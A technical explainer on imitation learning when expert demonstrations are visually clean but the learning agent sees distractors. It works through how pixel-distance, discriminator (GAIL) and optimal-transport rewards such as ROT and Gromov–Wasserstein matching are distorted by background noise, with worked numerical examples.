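# Imitation learning under visual distractors: why similarity rewards fail when the demonstrations are clean

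## Learning from demonstrations, and what changes when the agent sees a noisier world

Imitation learning methods train an agent, such as a robot controller, from recordings of a competent performer. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the agent's current input. The recordings, or demonstrations, replace the reward function that an engineer would otherwise have to write by hand.

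Demonstrations often come from a clean setting, while the agent practises where the camera image contains static, blocked-out pixels or a moving background. Most methods assume that the two settings are the same. In *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) call the expert's setting the expert environment and the agent's the learning environment. Rewarding the agent for resembling the expert, a common way to train imitators, goes wrong even when the task, body and physics are identical in both.

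### Copying the expert's actions

A convenient example is the simulated walker in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Eighteen numbers (positions, angles and their velocities) specify its state, and six numbers between -1 and 1 control its joints. In the "stand" task, it earns reward for keeping its torso upright and above a minimum height.

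Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to imitate a standing expert. It trains a network to predict what the expert did at each moment from what the expert observed, without any trial and error.

The classic weakness of behavioral cloning is that errors compound. If a cloned walker leans slightly further than the expert ever did, its posture lies outside the demonstrations, so its next action is less reliable and the lean grows. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and one error in a thousand, $T\epsilon$ is a single mistake, while $T^2\epsilon$ is 1,000, equivalent to a mistake at every step. Some problems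 do reach this worst case. Their remedy, DAgger, requires an expert who is available during training. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the growing dataset.

The walker's actions are continuous, and in theory imitation errors can grow faster with continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system damps small disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and deterministic. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it is in. Any smooth, deterministic policy that fits the demonstrations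 well then destabilises one of the two.

Demonstrations that cover the states widely enough avoid this result, and so can action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error of an ordinary policy can grow as $2^H$ over $H$ steps, while chunks of $k$ actions reduce the bound to the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$, provided the policy fits the expert over the whole chunk. For $k=8$ that is roughly $1.3^H$, which is still exponential but grows far more slowly.

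When the background is unfamiliar, a cloned policy trained only on clean images faces input outside its training data from the first frame, before it has made any mistake. Augmenting the training images can protect it from much of this visual change. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) finds a large performance gap for cloned robot policies under new backgrounds and added objects, 0.60 in simulation and 0.71 on real tasks. Laying random images over the training pictures cut the gap to 0.24 and 0.18. Adjusting the strength of the overlay with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter to the policy, cut it further, to 0.14 and 0.05. Li and colleagues' claim that cloning cannot handle a difference between the demonstration environment and the agent's own, because it never interacts with the latter, now looks too strong. However,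 augmentation does not give the policy any practice at recovering from its own errors.

### Building a reward and maximising it

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) at each step, and adjusts its policy to increase the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour earns the highest total, then trains the agent on that reward by reinforcement learning. During this training, the agent visits the states its own mistakes lead to and can learn what to do there. This can require a lot of computation, since many of the older algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward they consider.

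Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a shortcut, now known as GAIL. It rests on the notion of occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies add up to one. With $\gamma=0.99$, an expert that always stands has all its occupancy on upright states, while a walker that stands for 50 steps and then lies on the floor for good has about 40 per cent of its occupancy on upright states.

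Occupancy determines the policy, because dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ gives the probability of each action in that state. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore act the same way in every state they visit. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy. An algorithm can therefore match the expert's occupancy directly, without the inner loop of inverse reinforcement learning.

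Exact matching is hopeless with a handful of demonstrations, because nearly every state-action pair has a count of zero. GAIL replaces the counts with a discriminator, a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. Policy and discriminator pull in opposite directions on one objective:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

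Training alternates between the two. The agent runs its current policy and stores what happened; the discriminator takes a step towards telling those pairs from the expert's; the agent then takes a reinforcement learning step with the reward

$$r(s,a)=-\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr).$$

If the discriminator gives a pair a 90 per cent chance of coming from the expert, the reward is 2.30, compared with 0.11 for a pair at 10 per cent. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round and minimise a cost, which is equivalent.)

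*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the best possible discriminator as $D^*=\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_\pi+\rho_{\pi_E})$. Substituting it into the reward yields $r=\log(1+\rho_{\pi_E}/\rho_\pi)$, which is high where the expert goes often and the agent seldom, and zero where the expert never goes. When the agent's occupancy $\rho_\pi$ matches the expert's $\rho_{\pi_E}$, $D^*$ is one half everywhere and every pair earns $\log 2$, so the agent can't gain reward by changing its behavior. With $D^*$, the objective equals, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they are the same.

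GAIL needs few demonstrations but a great deal of practice. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with each demonstration trajectory thinned to about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder physics tasks, its agents nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 per cent. Cloning needed less expert data than GAIL on Reacher, a simple arm task. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted that GAIL could take 25 million steps of practice, and they cut that number about tenfold by reusing old experience. They also corrected a bias in the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative and so rewards an agent merely for keeping an episode going.

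The discriminator's reward is a similarity reward, computed from how closely the agent's data resemble the expert's. It doesn't directly measure whether the agent stands up, so it reflects success at the task only to the extent that resemblance does. The same is true of rewards that compare images by distance or match whole trajectories frame by frame.

### Same states, different images

Ho and Ermon's agents received the physical state as a list of numbers, but a robot with a camera receives an image that depends on more than the state. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process. It has states $S$, actions $A$, observations $X$, a transition function $T$ that gives the next state, and an observation function $U(x\mid s)$ that gives the probability of receiving observation $x$ in state $s$. It also has a reward $R$, a distribution over starting states $\rho_0$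 and the discount $\gamma$. Even a clean image of the walker shows only part of the state, because a single frame does not show how fast the walker is falling, so methods usually take several consecutive frames as input.

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, use two such processes to define visual mismatch:

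$$\text{expert: }(S,A,X,T,U_S,R,\rho_0,\gamma)\qquad\text{agent: }(S,A,X,T,U_T,R,\rho_0,\gamma).$$

The expert and the agent differ only in their observation functions, so the same state $s$ can give them different images. Each observation contains both task-relevant information and distractors, meaning anything that does not matter for the task. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver, who must watch the road, the signals and the other cars, but not the leaves on nearby trees.

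In the expert environment, the walker stands before a plain background. In the learning environment, a video plays behind it, as in the tests of *StarWM* (2026), where the video advances by one frame with each simulator step, whatever the agent does. A standing agent's joint angles can match the expert's exactly while most of the pixels differ. The moving background also makes the agent's own images of a single pose differ from one another. A correct reward would be the same for all of these images. According to Li and colleagues, a similarity reward would probably give the robot a low score because of the background, even when it stands as the expert does.

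Researchers can reproduce this situation exactly. *Segment to Focus* (2026) renders every state of an expert's run twice, once clean and once with distractors, keeping the camera and time step the same. The experts act on joint readings, not images, so the distractors cannot change what they do. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) makes nine versions of each run, with zero to eight moving distractors. It cuts the distractors from other recordings of task objects and recolours them, so that they look and move like objects the agent should attend to. In both cases, any loss of performance between versions must come from the images.

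Two related problems are easy to confuse with visual mismatch. *DIDA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the reverse case, in which the agent's own data are clean but noise, such as random offsets or scrambled sensor channels, has corrupted the demonstrations. In their work on RIME, Chae and colleagues change the dynamics, for instance gravity or the robot's mass, so that the same action in the same state has a different outcome.

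### Where the mismatch comes from, and where researchers test it

Agents often learn from clean demonstrations and then work in messier scenes because demonstrations are expensive. Li and colleagues give the example of a real robot arm so delicate and costly that the expert data may have to come from a simulator that resembles the real scene without reproducing it. A robot taught at a laboratory bench and then moved to a kitchen faces a similar mismatch, since the lamps, walls and clutter change while the arm stays the same. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) tests this kind of change on a real robot. It trains policies only on demonstrations from the original scene, then adds or dims a light, or places a red book and a multicoloured toy tower in the work area. Recording new demonstrations for every new scene would remove the mismatch, but it would also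 remove much of the saving expected from imitation learning.

Most experiments take place in simulation, on four test beds:

- The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies with standard tasks, the walker among them. Episodes last 1,000 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so scores run from 0 to 1,000.
- The Distracting Control Suite adds random colours, video backgrounds and camera movement to six of those tasks and leaves the physics alone.
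- Meta-World is a collection of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.
- Adroit is a simulated human-like hand for dexterous tasks, some of which give a reward only on success.

The Control Suite computes its reward from the physical state, so a video behind the walker cannot change it directly. Experimenters can withhold this true reward from the agent during training and use it afterwards to check whether imitation worked. The suite's episodes also have a fixed length, which mostly prevents the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found.

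Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, trained reinforcement learning agents on clean images with the true reward, then measured how much their scores fell when distractors were added at test time. Colour changes did the least harm and backgrounds the most. The best agents lost half their score when an unfamiliar background made up less than a tenth of the blend with the original one. Training with video backgrounds from the start helped, but only up to a point. An imitating agent in a noisy learning environment also trains among distractors, but it lacks the true reward. Its substitute reward comes from comparing its noisy images with an expert's clean ones.

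## How visual noise corrupts a similarity score: pixel distance, discriminator and optimal transport

How much a distractor harms learning depends on how the reward measures similarity. The distractor may lower the reward of every pose by the same amount, which does little harm. It may also shrink the difference in reward between a good pose and a bad one until there is almost nothing to learn from, or give the bad pose the higher reward. The calculations below cover pixel distance, discriminators and optimal transport, using illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

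### Comparing images pixel by pixel

The simplest similarity reward is minus the squared distance between an agent image and an expert image. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) uses frames of 84 by 84 pixels. A colour frame of that size has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 values, which here run from 0 to 1.

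Suppose the walker holds one leg in the wrong place, and this changes 2 per cent of the values by 0.5. The squared distance from the expert's image is

$$0.02\times 21{,}168\times 0.5^2\approx 106.$$

Now suppose the walker stands exactly as the expert does, but white noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 covers its image. Ignoring the clipping of values at 0 and 1, the expected squared distance is

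$$21{,}168\times 0.1^2\approx 212.$$

The noise adds twice as much to the pixel distance as the misplaced leg does, but all the agent's images are noisy, and the noise adds nearly the same amount to each. Its contribution is a sum of 21,168 independent terms, and that sum has a standard deviation of about 2. The distance is about 212 in every frame for the correct pose and about 318 for the wrong one. The gap of 106 is some 30 times the random variation in the comparison, so the correct pose practically always has the smaller distance.

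A background video changes this, because its pixels change together and their differences don't average out. Suppose the video fills 80 per cent of the image. A bright frame that differs from the expert's plain background by 0.2 (root mean square) adds 677 to the squared distance, and a darker frame that differs by 0.15 adds 381. A walker in the correct pose against the bright frame then has a squared distance of 677, while one with a misplaced leg against the darker frame has 381 + 106 = 487, so the wrong pose gets the higher reward.

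If the video plays on regardless of what the agent does, such reversals cancel out over a long enough period, because every pose appears against the same mixture of bright and dark frames. But the agent needs extra practice. With a background term that varies by about 150, it needs roughly 36 unrelated video frames per pose before the gap of 106 reaches three standard deviations of the averaged noise, and it needs more than that in practice because successive frames of a video are closely related. The error becomes systematic when the agent's behaviour influences the background. If the camera follows the walker, for example, the walker can raise its reward by stopping in front of a dark wall.

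Whether the distance is squared also matters. The misplaced leg changes the ordinary, unsquared distance by 10.3 in clean images, 3.3 under the white noise and 2.0 in front of the bright video frame, because the distractor adds a term under the square root that reduces the effect of every other term.

Li and colleagues argue that distance in image space cannot measure the similarity of states, so they compute rewards from the output of an encoder instead. This claim is too strong for squared distance under white noise, where an encoder can even do worse than the raw pixels. Suppose an encoder reduces the image to 50 numbers, the size of the feature vector in Haldar and colleagues' networks, by projecting it onto 50 random directions. On average, the misplaced leg adds 0.25 to the squared distance and the noise adds 0.5. The random variation in a comparison of the two poses is about 0.17,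 so the gap between them is only 1.4 times the variation, compared with 30 times for raw pixels, and the wrong pose comes out closer about 7 per cent of the time. The encoder does worse because it loses most of the averaging over thousands of pixels that made the pixel distance reliable.

Unlike a random encoder, a trained one can concentrate on the leg. But training only on clean images doesn't teach it to suppress noise, and its nonlinear layers can turn random noise into a systematic error. Many networks contain units that subtract one pixel from its neighbour and output zero if the result is negative. On a plain wall, such a unit outputs zero, but adding the same white noise raises its average output to 0.056, as though the wall had faint edges everywhere. The noise hardly changes the average output of a unit that already responds strongly to a real edge. The shift in the embedding therefore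 depends on what the image shows, including the pose, and can differ from frame to frame.

### Asking a discriminator

GAIL's reward comes from a classifier, so its weakness is different. For the best possible discriminator, the odds $D/(1-D)$ equal the ratio of expert to agent occupancy. If pose and background vary independently of each other, the odds split into two factors:

$$\frac{D}{1-D}=r\lambda.$$

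The pose evidence $r$ is how often the expert adopts a pose divided by how often the agent does. It is 1 for a pose they adopt equally often, and 0.1 for one the agent adopts ten times as often, such as lying on the floor. The distractor evidence $\lambda$ is the same ratio for the background. Without visual mismatch, $\lambda=1$. When the agent's images can be recognized by their backgrounds, $\lambda$ is very small for all of them.

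GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ becomes $\log(1+r\lambda)$. A common alternative, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, becomes $\log r+\log\lambda$. The table compares them for the two poses.

| $\lambda$ | $-\log(1-D)$ at $r=1$ | at $r=0.1$ | gap | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ at $r=1$ | at $r=0.1$ | gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.598 | 0 | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.085 | −2.30 | −4.61 | 2.30 |
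| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | −4.61 | −6.91 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | −6.91 | −9.21 | 2.30 |

With GAIL's reward, the incentive to get up from the floor falls from about 0.60 to 0.0009. Multiplying the reward by a thousand wouldn't help, because it would enlarge every other fluctuation by the same factor. A video frame that happens to raise $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.0010 to the reward of the good pose, which is more than the 0.0009 gap between the poses.

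With the alternative reward, the gap stays at 2.30 and the distractor only subtracts a constant, which is 6.91 at $\lambda=0.001$. This doesn't change which policy is best in the Control Suite's fixed-length episodes, but where an episode can end early, a large negative reward at every step gives the agent a reason to end it.

This immunity belongs to the ideal discriminator, which training doesn't usually produce. On an agent image, the classifier's training loss is $-\log(1-D)$, the same expression as GAIL's reward. Once the classifier has learned to use the background, taking the pose into account changes that loss by only about 0.0009. The gradient is also small. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is $D$, which is 0.5 for an undecided classifier and 0.001 for one that has settled on the background, a 500-fold drop. The network's output may therefore never include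 the term $\log r$, in which case no change of reward formula can recover it. With few demonstrations, the classifier can also memorise accidental details, such as where irrelevant blocks lay on a table.

In the extreme case, every expert image is clean and every agent image is noisy, so $\lambda$ is exactly zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimises then stays at its maximum, $\log 2$, whatever the agent does. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same saturation early in ordinary imitation, when the learner visits states the expert never visited. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the reason for replacing a discriminator with optimal transport when teaching a humanoid robot to walk. In both cases the gap can close as the agent improves, but under visual mismatch it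 can't, because practice doesn't remove the distracting video from the agent's images.

Some methods keep the adversarial set-up but replace the classifier with a critic, a network whose output can differ between two inputs by no more than the distance between them. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance the agent's data would have to move to match the expert's. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two single points. The Wasserstein distance between them is how far apart they are, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, is infinite whenever they differ. For the walker in front of the bright video frame, correcting the leg lowers the pixel distance from 28.0 to 26.0, about a fifth of the drop in clean images, where it would fall from 10.3 to zero.

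### Matching whole trajectories

Optimal transport can also produce a reward without an adversary. It takes the frames of one agent trajectory and one expert trajectory and finds the cheapest way of matching them. With $T$ frames on each side, the calculation uses two tables. The cost matrix $C$ holds the dissimilarity $C_{t,t'}$ between agent frame $t$ and expert frame $t'$. The coupling $\mu$ holds the share $\mu_{t,t'}$ of agent frame $t$ that goes to expert frame $t'$. Its entries are never negative, and each row and each column adds up to $1/T$, so every frame carries equal weight. The best coupling $\mu^*$ has the lowest total cost, and each agent frame receives minus its own part of that cost as a reward:

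$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\sum_{t,t'}C_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'},\qquad r_t=-\sum_{t'}C_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

In one example, the expert's three frames show a walker crouching, then half-risen, then upright. The agent crouches, gets halfway up, and ends between half-risen and upright.

| | Expert 1: crouching | Expert 2: half-risen | Expert 3: upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: crouching | **0.1** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
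| Agent 2: half-risen | 0.5 | **0.1** | 0.5 |
| Agent 3: not quite upright | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

The frames can be paired one to one in six ways. The bold entries have the smallest sum, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the next smallest is 0.9, so the coupling puts 1/3 on each bold entry. The rewards are −0.033, −0.033 and −0.1. The last frame gets the lowest reward because the agent has not finished standing up.

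For $N$ frames, an exact solution takes on the order of $N^3\log N$ operations, which is slow when every episode needs a new solution. Most methods therefore add an entropy term, weighted by a number $\varepsilon$, that favours couplings that spread their weight out. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this version approximately. It starts with the table $\exp(-C/\varepsilon)$, rescales each row to add up to $1/T$, does the same for each column, and repeats until the rows and columns all add up to nearly $1/T$. Each round takes about $N^2$ operations. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing $\varepsilon$ on the scale of typical costs, because a very small value makes the algorithm slow and fragile, and a very large one spreads each frame over the whole expert trajectory.

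Now let a distractor in agent frame $t$ add the same amount $a_t$ to that frame's cost against every expert frame. For any permitted coupling, the total cost becomes

$$\sum_{t,t'}(C_{t,t'}+a_t)\,\mu_{t,t'}=\sum_{t,t'}C_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}+\sum_t a_t\sum_{t'}\mu_{t,t'}=\sum_{t,t'}C_{t,t'}\,\mu_{t,t'}+\frac1T\sum_t a_t.$$

The last step uses the fact that each row of $\mu$ adds up to $1/T$. The extra term is the same for all couplings, so the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The entropy term doesn't contain the costs, so the result also holds for the Sinkhorn version, where the extra factor $\exp(-a_t/\varepsilon)$ drops out when the algorithm first rescales the row. The reward has no such protection:

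$$r'_t=r_t-\frac{a_t}{T}.$$

If a bright video frame adds 0.6 to every entry in the second row, the total for each of the six pairings rises by 0.6, so the bold one remains the best. But the reward of agent frame 2 drops from −0.033 to −0.233. It is now the lowest of the three rewards, although the agent's pose matches the expert's as well as before.

### When the extra cost only adds noise, and when it misleads

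Squared pixel distance comes close to satisfying this condition. The clean expert frames share one plain background, so a video frame behind the agent is about equally far from all of them, apart from the pixels that the body covers. With white noise, the distance satisfies the condition almost exactly. In these cases the matching is right but the rewards are noisy. If $a_t$ doesn't depend on what the agent does, every policy receives the same expected penalty over a fixed-length episode, so the distractor doesn't change which policy is best.

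Some methods transform the reward before the agent trains on it, so the penalty is no longer simply subtracted. Optimal Transport Reward labelling, as described by Zhu and colleagues, uses $5\exp(T r_t)$, and an extra cost of $a_t$ multiplies that reward by $\exp(-a_t)$. An extra cost of 0.6 leaves 55 per cent of the difference between a good frame and a bad one, and an extra cost of 5 leaves less than 1 per cent. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) uses similar transformations because raw transport costs are large early in training and cluster near zero once the agent is close to the expert. A permanent visual offset keeps the agent's rewards from ever reaching the range such a transformation was meant for.

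If a black square covers part of the agent's image, the pixel differences in that region no longer depend on the agent's pose, only on how bright the expert's frame is there. This moves the agent's frame closer to expert frames that are dark in that spot. If the square hides the legs, the matching may pair a kneeling agent with a standing expert.

Cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, breaks it less visibly. Noise unrelated to the expert's images lengthens the agent's vector without changing its overlap with them. If the cosine shrinks by a factor $s$, a cost $c$ becomes

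$$(1-s)+s\,c.$$

The first part is constant along the row, so it doesn't affect the matching. But the factor $s$ shrinks the differences within the row, so a noisy frame has less influence on the matching than a clean one. Suppose there are two expert frames and two agent frames, A and B, where A's costs are 0 and 0.6 and B's are 0 and 0.4. The pairing with the lower total cost gives the first expert frame to A, at 0.4 against 0.6. If noise in A's image halves the cosine ($s=0.5$), A's costs become 0.5 and 0.8, and the best pairing now gives the first expert frame to B, at 0.8 against 0.9. B's reward rises from −0.2 to 0 although B hasn't changed. An agent that can influence which of its frames come out clean would learn to exploit this.

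When noise shrinks the cost differences in every row by the same factor, the exact coupling stays the same, but the Sinkhorn coupling spreads out, since halving all cost differences has the same effect as doubling $\varepsilon$. A spread-out coupling compares each agent frame with a mixture of expert frames. Zou and colleagues point out that in walking, an average over different phases of the gait can lose the leg movement that each expert frame contains. With squared distance, if half of a frame's weight goes to an expert pose at $-a$ and half to one at $+a$, the reward is highest at the midpoint, a pose the expert never takes.

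An encoder can shift the embedding of a noisy frame in any direction, including towards the wrong expert frame. Suppose noise changes the second row of the three-by-three example from 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, so that the half-risen agent now resembles the crouching expert. The optimal pairing then matches agent frame 2 with expert frame 1 and moves agent frame 1 to expert frame 2. The reward of agent frame 1 falls from −0.033 to −0.167, even though its own image was clean. If the encoder makes this mistake every time the pose appears, more training will not average it out.

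### ROT, a method with both weak points

Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT; Haldar et al., 2022) is the usual reference point for optimal-transport rewards on images. It computes costs as cosine distances between the outputs of a learned encoder, so both of these biases can affect it.

ROT begins with behaviour cloning on the expert's images and actions. The cloned policy then practises in the environment. At the end of each episode, the Sinkhorn algorithm matches the agent's frames to the expert's, and every step receives its transport reward. A critic network learns to predict the future reward $Q$ of each action, and the policy maximises

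$$(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,\pi(s))\bigr]-\alpha\,w\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert a^e-\pi(s^e)\rVert^2\bigr].$$

The second term keeps the policy close to the expert's actions $a^e$ on the expert's observations $s^e$, with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.03. The weight $w$ is the fraction of sampled states in which the critic rates the original cloned policy above the current one. It falls as the current policy overtakes the clone, so it needs no hand-set schedule. Haldar and colleagues needed this term because the critic starts untrained, and its first updates would otherwise ruin the cloned policy.

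The encoder keeps changing during practice, which would constantly alter the rewards, so ROT calculates them with a separate copy of the encoder that it updates only every 20,000 steps. This makes the reward steadier than a discriminator's, but it doesn't make a noisy frame any more similar to a clean one. The anchor doesn't help much either, because it controls what the policy does on the expert's clean observations.

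ROT worked well when the agent and expert shared a visual setting. Across 20 simulated tasks, it reached 90 per cent of expert performance 7.8 times faster on average than the strongest earlier methods. On the walker's "stand" task it needed 80,000 steps, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed 400,000. On 14 tasks with a real robot arm, ROT succeeded 90.1 per cent of the time after one human demonstration and an hour of practice, compared with 36.1 per cent for behaviour cloning and 14.6 per cent for an adversarial version of the same method. Li and colleagues later ran ROT with noise in the learning environment.

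Two of the real tasks show the limits of a visual reward even without distractors. ROT did much worse at pressing a switch and at the hardest version of putting a peg in a box. Haldar and colleagues suspect that the camera image didn't show success clearly enough, since a peg behind the box looks much like a peg inside it.

### Choosing what counts as close

The ground cost is the function that fills in the cost matrix. Zhu and colleagues call it the main modelling choice in these methods and warn that a poor one can produce misleading rewards from a transport plan. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the formula usually matters less than the features it operates on.

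*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Euclidean and cosine distance on six tasks and reports average scores of 71.3 and 70.7, respectively. The difference can be larger on single tasks. In *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025), cosine distance scores 30.7 on one task with altered joints, against 16.9 for plain and 15.6 for squared Euclidean distance, though the results vary widely between runs. On a walker with altered gravity, the Euclidean versions score up to 44.2 and cosine distance scores 36.5. These tasks change the physics, but the calculations above suggest that a purely visual shift could produce larger differences between the formulas, since squared distance turns unrelated noise into a constant and cosine distance does not.

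Changing the features has a larger effect. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Euclidean distance between states ignores what the agent can reach. Two points on either side of a wall are close together, but the way round may be long. The method collects 10,000 pairs of successive states from random behaviour and uses them to train a network to predict which states the agent will pass through on the way to a goal. It then trains a Wasserstein critic on distances between states in the network's internal representation.

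With a single expert trajectory, the average score across four simulated bodies was 99.07 with the embedding and 74.36 without it. The experts scored between 88 and 117. The embedding made almost no difference on the one-legged hopper (108.84 against 108.34) but a large one on the four-legged ant (90.53 against 40.72). Two embeddings trained with contrastive losses, which pull related states together and push others apart, averaged about 87. In a maze, Yang and colleagues also shifted the starting state at random, which lowered the score from 144.59 to 143.42 with the embedding and from 117.91 to −17.00 without it.

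This is good evidence that the ground cost can determine whether imitation works, but the inputs were lists of physical quantities, not images. The same method might fail with visual distractors, because a video that advances one frame per step is very predictable, and an embedding that captures which observation follows which could end up encoding the video.

Other methods train the features on the transport cost itself. In Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the encoder is trained to maximise the cost between agent and expert, so that the reward reflects real differences. With clean demonstrations and a noisy agent, the background is the easiest difference to enlarge, so the encoder has the same problem as the discriminator. *EgoBridge* (2025), which combines human and robot data, instead trains its encoder to minimise the cost between the two sources. That can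 remove a visual offset, but if behaviour differs along with appearance, it can also remove the difference in behaviour. Early in training, most agent frames show a walker on the floor and most expert frames show one standing, so an encoder trained only to bring the two sets together could give both poses the same embedding.

A constant offset matters less when the score only has to cross a threshold. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) uses optimal transport to detect failures. It matches a robot's attempt to its demonstrations using embeddings from the robot's own policy, whose vision network was pretrained on other images, and raises an alarm when the transport cost is unusually high. On four real tasks, including pouring marbles and folding a towel, the detector was nearly 95 per cent accurate. The threshold was set from successful attempts by the same robot, and the scene was arranged identically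 for every trial, so the threshold already accounts for any visual difference that all attempts share. An agent learning from scratch has no successful attempts for calibrating its reward.

Even with better features, the standard coupling ignores the order of frames. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which an agent that visits the expert's locations in reverse order earns the same transport reward as one that visits them in the correct order. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) addresses this by allowing matches only between frames from similar times. It also averages the cost over a short window of frames, on the grounds that single-frame cosine costs are noisy. Averaging helps against static that changes with every frame, but much less against a slowly moving background.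 The row argument still applies under the time limit, since each agent frame must distribute the same total weight as before.

Huey and colleagues go further and drop the coupling. Their reward, ORCA, estimates the probability that the agent has passed through all the demonstration's frames in order. On Meta-World, when the demonstrations ran at a different pace from the agent, ORCA averaged 0.50 of the expert's score, against 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. But a visual offset could hurt ORCA more than ordinary transport, because its probability is a product with one factor $\exp(-\lambda_T d)$ per demonstration frame, where $d$ is the distance to that frame and $\lambda_T$ is a fixed scale. If a distractor lowers each factor by 10 per cent, the reward for a 50-frame demonstration falls to $0.9^{50}$, or about half a per cent, of its original value.

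### Matching relations instead of images

Gromov–Wasserstein matching avoids comparing an agent image with an expert image at all. It measures distances within the agent's data and, separately, within the expert's, and looks for a coupling that makes the two sets of distances agree:

$$\min_{\mu}\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\bigl|d_{\text{agent}}(x_i,x_k)-d_{\text{expert}}(y_j,y_l)\bigr|^p\,\mu_{i,j}\,\mu_{k,l}.$$

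If agent frames $i$ and $k$ are far apart, their partners $j$ and $l$ should be far apart too. *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021) turned this into a reward for agents whose bodies, states and actions differ from the expert's. Its agents learned optimal behaviour in simulated control tasks from one demonstration in another domain. Zhu and colleagues recommend the approach when a direct comparison is meaningless or dominated by irrelevant variation, and note that it takes more computation than ordinary optimal transport.

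For visual mismatch, the recommendation holds only in part. White noise adds about 424 to the squared distance between any two different agent images, because both are noisy. This amount is the same for all pairs, so the relations between images are preserved. A background video adds a different amount to each pair. The squared distance between two images of the same standing pose is about 1,350 when the backgrounds are unrelated bright frames, while the misplaced leg accounts for 106. The distances within the agent's data therefore depend mostly on the video. Ordinary transport with squared distance would have kept the right coupling here, because the expert's background is plain and the video therefore adds the same amount to every entry in a given row of the cost matrix.

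The distances between poses can also match equally well in more than one way. Crouching, half-risen and upright poses are evenly spaced along a line, so the distances between them are the same in reverse order. A walker that starts upright and sinks to a crouch could therefore perfectly match an expert that rises from a crouch, unless uneven spacing or the actions distinguish the two directions.

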